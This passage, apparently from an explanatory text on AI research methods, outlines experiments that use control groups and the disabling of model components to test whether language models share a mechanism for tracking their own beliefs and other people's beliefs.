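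The third group would show how much of the improvement came from training in general. Because training can change a model's behaviour, the researchers would have to measure that behaviour again before scoring the predictions.

Researchers could also disable the components a model uses to track other people's beliefs. If its reports about its own beliefs also became inaccurate, while its answers about outdated maps stayed accurate, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism for understanding minds. If its answers about maps became inaccurate too, the mechanism would be more general. If only its answers about other people became inaccurate, the model would show the dissociation that researchers have been looking for in autism.
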